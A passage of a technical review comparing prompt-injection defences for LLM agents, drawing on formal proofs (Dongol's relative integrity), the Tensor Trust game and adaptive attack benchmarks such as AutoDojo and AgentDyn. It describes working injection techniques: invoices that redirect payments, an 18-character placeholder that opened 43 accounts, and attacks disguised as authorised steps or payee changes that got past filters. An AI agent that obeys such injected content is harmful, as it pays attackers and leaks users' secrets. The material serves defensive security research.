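Dongol's proofs hold for every model because they assume that the attacker chooses what the model obeys. They also assume that the planner fixed the plan before the agent read anything untrusted. Dongol checked the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. They don't cover side channels or attacks that only stop the agent from working.

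### Four versions of Bob's invoice

Dongol illustrates the test with four invoices, and an agent that obeys each of them. The amounts here follow the running example.

| What the invoice contains | What the agent does | Could the reference do the same? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bill | Pays Bob £480 | Yes | Accepted |
| An instruction to change the payee | Pays Mallory £480 | Yes, from an invoice with Mallory in the payee field | Accepted |
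| An instruction to make an extra payment | Pays Bob £480 and Mallory £1,000 | No, it pays only once | Rejected |
| An instruction to delete the email afterwards | Pays Bob £480 and deletes the email | No, it never deletes anything in this task | Rejected |

The proof for the third invoice works by counting payment calls. The plan has one payment command and never returns to it, so any run of the reference makes at most one payment and cannot match a run that makes two.

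### Should the changed payee pass?

The argument for accepting the second invoice, even though the user loses £480 to Mallory, is that an attacker who can write an instruction in the invoice can also write their own name in the payee field. Obeying the instruction gives the attacker nothing new, because a model that ignored every instruction would still send them the money. Dongol therefore treats the problem as a weakness in the plan, to be fixed by changing the plan.

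Suppose the plan pays only accounts the user has saved. The reference then never pays Mallory, so an agent that can be made to pay her fails the test. If an agent has relative integrity, it obeys every rule about trusted inputs and effects that the reference always obeys, even in runs the attacker can change. A developer can therefore check the payee rule once, on the plan, without considering how the model might behave.

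The argument is weaker when the attacker controls only part of the invoice. In *GreyZone*'s banking example, the attacker could write a free-text note but could not change the payee in the bank's records. If a tester labeled that whole invoice untrusted, the reference could read a different invoice that named Mallory, which this attacker could not have written. The agent would then pass the test even though the note had redirected the payment. Labeling the bank's record trusted fixes this, because the reference would then pay only the vendor on record.

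The verdict on the changed payee correctly shows that the model added no danger by following instructions, but it doesn't establish that the user was safe. Someone still has to judge whether the plan was safe to begin with.

A better plan also lets the test detect more attacks. Suppose the plan pays only if the invoice matches the user's order for £480, and a hidden instruction makes the model report a match for a £900 invoice. The reference compares the two correctly and would never pay £900, so the agent fails the test. Relative integrity can therefore detect some branch steering, the kind of attack that STEER-Bench measures.

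### Verdicts on common defences

Dongol pairs relative integrity with relative security, a confidentiality property under which the agent may leak only what the reference would also leak. The table gives the proved verdicts for small agents, most of which read a secret from the user and an email from the attacker.

| Defence | Integrity | Confidentiality | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
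| None | Fails | Fails | The injection can make the agent send the secret |
| Tools revoked before or at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | The injection arrives too late to use them |
| Tools revoked between reading the email and reading the secret | Fails | Fails | The injection can first send what is already in memory |
| Tools revoked after both reads | Fails | Fails | The injection can first send the secret |
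| Tools restored in a fresh session | Holds | Holds | The email is no longer in the model's context |
| Tools restored with the email still in context | Fails | Fails | The old injection can use the restored tools |
| Allow-list with one web address and no data attached | Fails | Holds | The injection can cause an extra, harmless-looking request |
| Dual-LLM without tags | Holds | Fails | The quarantined model can put secrets in an answer the plan sends |
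| Dual-LLM with tags | Holds | Holds | The tags stop answers based on secrets from being sent |
| User approval of a tool | Fails | Fails | The injection can use the approval for its own call |
| User approval of one exact call | Holds | Holds | No other call can use the approval |

The two rows on restoring tools support the advice to restart a planner before giving back its rights. A loop that restores the payment tool for each new invoice is unsafe if the previous invoice is still in the conversation history.

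An allow-list restricts the arguments of a call but not the number of calls. In a model of AgentDojo's bill-paying task, Dongol proved that a list of known billers blocks every injected payment to anyone off the list. An injection could still cause a listed biller to be paid twice.

The dual-LLM agents pass the integrity test despite the risk of a false account number, for the same reason they pass it despite the changed payee. The tags in Dongol's agent also block its honest reply, because that reply uses the secret too.

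The verdict on approving an exact call assumes that the model eventually stops obeying an injection and that the user's approval is genuine. The second assumption is optimistic, because many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. An attacker who can see the timing of calls may also learn whether an injected call matched the one the user approved.

Dongol proved that revoking tools at the first untrusted read works for every plan in the paper's basic agent language, as long as the monitor revokes every tool an injection could call and no trusted input restores them early. Most of the other results each cover one small agent, so they may not generalise to, for example, another dual-LLM agent.

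An agent may pass the test and still be useless. For example, an agent that loses its payment tool when it opens Bob's email cannot pay him, but it still passes. The test does not penalise this failure because the reference runs under the same monitor.

### One input that opened 43 accounts

Some attacks satisfy both properties and still do serious harm. Dongol's clearest example uses records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts with prompts. Each prompt contains a secret access code and tells a model to grant access to anyone who enters it. One 18-character input opened 43 accounts with 36 different codes, although it contained none of them. The input was a placeholder that referred to the correct password, and the model accepted it as if it were the password.

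Accounts in the game hold only money, so Dongol placed an invented secret record behind each one and replayed the model's recorded answers. Relative integrity held, because a player with the right code would have obtained the same record. Confidentiality held too, because the reference already reveals whether a guessed code is right. But with the reference, no single input could have obtained all 43 records.

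Dongol's third property, relative robustness, rules this out. It requires relative integrity and also that the reference reproduce each leak and the accompanying effects in the same runs. For a support desk that asks a quarantined model whether an email contains the customer's credential, Dongol proved that this property holds exactly when the model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials, which no one can guarantee for a language model.

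The solution is to have ordinary code compare the credentials instead of the model. The model may extract a credential from the email, but it doesn't see the correct one. In the replay, this design rejected the placeholder and accepted every genuine credential. Revoking access after the first untrusted read also stopped the attack, but it kept the system from serving any legitimate users.

Dongol selected the 43 accounts because this input had worked on them, so they are not a random sample. Players had tried it on 77 suitable accounts, and it failed on 34. The data accompanied a 2024 paper, so newer models may do better.

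The need for an invented record also shows a gap in the test. Suppose the agent pays any invoice that quotes a private order number, and a model decides whether the number is right. An attacker who fools the model gets paid without knowing the number. All three properties could still hold, because an invoice with the right number would lead to the same payment and no secret has leaked. A developer should have code compare the numbers even if the agent passes the test.

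### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance to attacks that someone wrote before seeing the defence, so its results can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks against twelve defences that work on the model or its text, for example through special prompts, extra training or filters. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

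They attacked the defences by repeatedly writing a text, scoring the result and using the score to write a better one. Depending on the defence, they used the model's gradients, reinforcement learning or a search in which a language model rewrote the best attempts. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences were spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's actions as steps the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Dongol's proofs also show that spotlighting provides neither integrity nor confidentiality if the model obeys the attacker despite the marking.

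Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests differed. Some of the defences were also meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content, which is a different problem. None of the twelve enforced a policy outside the model, so the study does not show how CaMeL or FIDES would perform.

### Progent

*Progent* (2025) describes a monitor that enforces a policy outside the model. Ordinary code checks each tool call against rules that allow or forbid tools and can restrict their arguments. A language model can write these rules from the user's request. After a tool returns a result, a model decides whether the rules need to change and, if so, updates them.

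The updates help when a task needs something the initial rules did not cover, but they let untrusted text influence the policy. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for giving unrestricted tool results to the model that updates the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that hostile results may loosen the rules, and that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete.

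For Bob's invoice, Progent's initial rules can include his account number only if the user has supplied it. Otherwise, the rules could allow payments to any account, or the model that updates them could add the number from the email. An attacker who changed the number in the email would get paid either way, because Progent does not track where an argument came from.

Progent's designers report that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the designers also attacked the updating model and found success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own small test, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. Their adapted attack disguised the attacker's action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised, so that the updating model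 would permit it. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent with adapted attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
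| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack, though it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The result for the adapted attack is much harder to interpret. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the standard attack, so a good one should do at least as well. This one did worse on average, probably because the disguise meant to fool the updating model also made the agent less likely to act. The 2.6% may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to Progent's defence.

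Narisetty and colleagues wrote one attack by hand and did not refine it against Progent's responses. They did not try attacks that used only permitted tools, such as changing the account on Bob's invoice. They tested eight user tasks in each of three environments. In one of these, Workspace, every attack failed even without a defence, so it contributed nothing to the security comparison. A stronger agent might complete more of the user's tasks but also more of the attacker's. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a security company that builds products on the same principle as Progent, but they state most of these limits themselves.

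### AutoDojo

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader adaptive test with ten defences and five main models. The attacker starts with known injections and counts how often each succeeds across several user tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro then studies the best attempts, guesses why the others failed and writes a new one. It has six rounds, sees only the successes and does not know which defence the agent uses.

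The table shows some of the results, in percentages, for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. PIGuard and DataFilter filter out suspected injections. ROPE is a monitor that accepts a sensitive argument only if its value came from the user.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
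| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time but let through more than a quarter of the adapted attacks. The defences that limit actions held up much better, although DRIFT's attack success rate more than doubled, possibly because it relies partly on a model to find injected instructions. CaMeL stopped every attack in this test, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

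One successful attack on PIGuard closely resembles Bob's invoice. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wrote their own account number as ordinary payment details, with a notice that the payee had changed. Nothing in the text looked like a command, so the filter let it through and the agent paid the attacker. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL or ROPE on the banking tasks with this model, because both check where the recipient's account number came from.

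Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the user's request left more to be filled in from the content. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as a payee (as with Bob's invoice), and 87.5% when the content determined what the agent should do.

The test is still easier than Nasr and colleagues' was. An attacker who knew the defence and had more than six rounds might do better, particularly against Progent's updating model. AutoDojo also has to return a new injection even if a known one works better, so some of its scores fall below the fixed attack's. Ma is also the first author of ROPE, so someone else should repeat that comparison.

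Newer models make the defences harder to compare. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time, so a low attack success rate against a defended agent is weak evidence that the defence works.

### AgentDyn's longer tasks

All tasks in *AgentDyn* require replanning, and its attack is fixed, so it mainly tests whether defended agents can still complete their tasks. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the attack success rate.

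| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 37.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 1.7 | 30.0 / 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 / 20.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 25.0 / 1.6 | 36.7 / 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0 / 11.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 0.0 | 33.3 / 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 / 11.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 0.5 | 11.7 / 5.9 |

CaMeL again completed no tasks, so its perfect security score has no practical value here. Progent had reduced GPT-4o-mini's usefulness by only 3.5 percentage points in Ma and colleagues' test, but the loss was far larger on AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks offer about 33 tools on average, and the model that sets Progent's permissions often assigned the wrong ones. These errors accumulated over long tasks until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT kept more of its usefulness by approving some steps outside its original plan.

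The researchers told all the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. This kept runs from stalling but removed the usual remedy when a policy blocks a legitimate action. They chose these older models partly because newer ones had probably been trained on the same kind of attack, and they concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models.

Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in data, had the best balance of task completion and security on this benchmark. It completed 55% of tasks when there was no attack, and 9% of attacks succeeded. But Nasr and colleagues included Meta SecAlign among the twelve defences they attacked adaptively, and Narisetty and colleagues put the success rate of those attacks against it at 96%.
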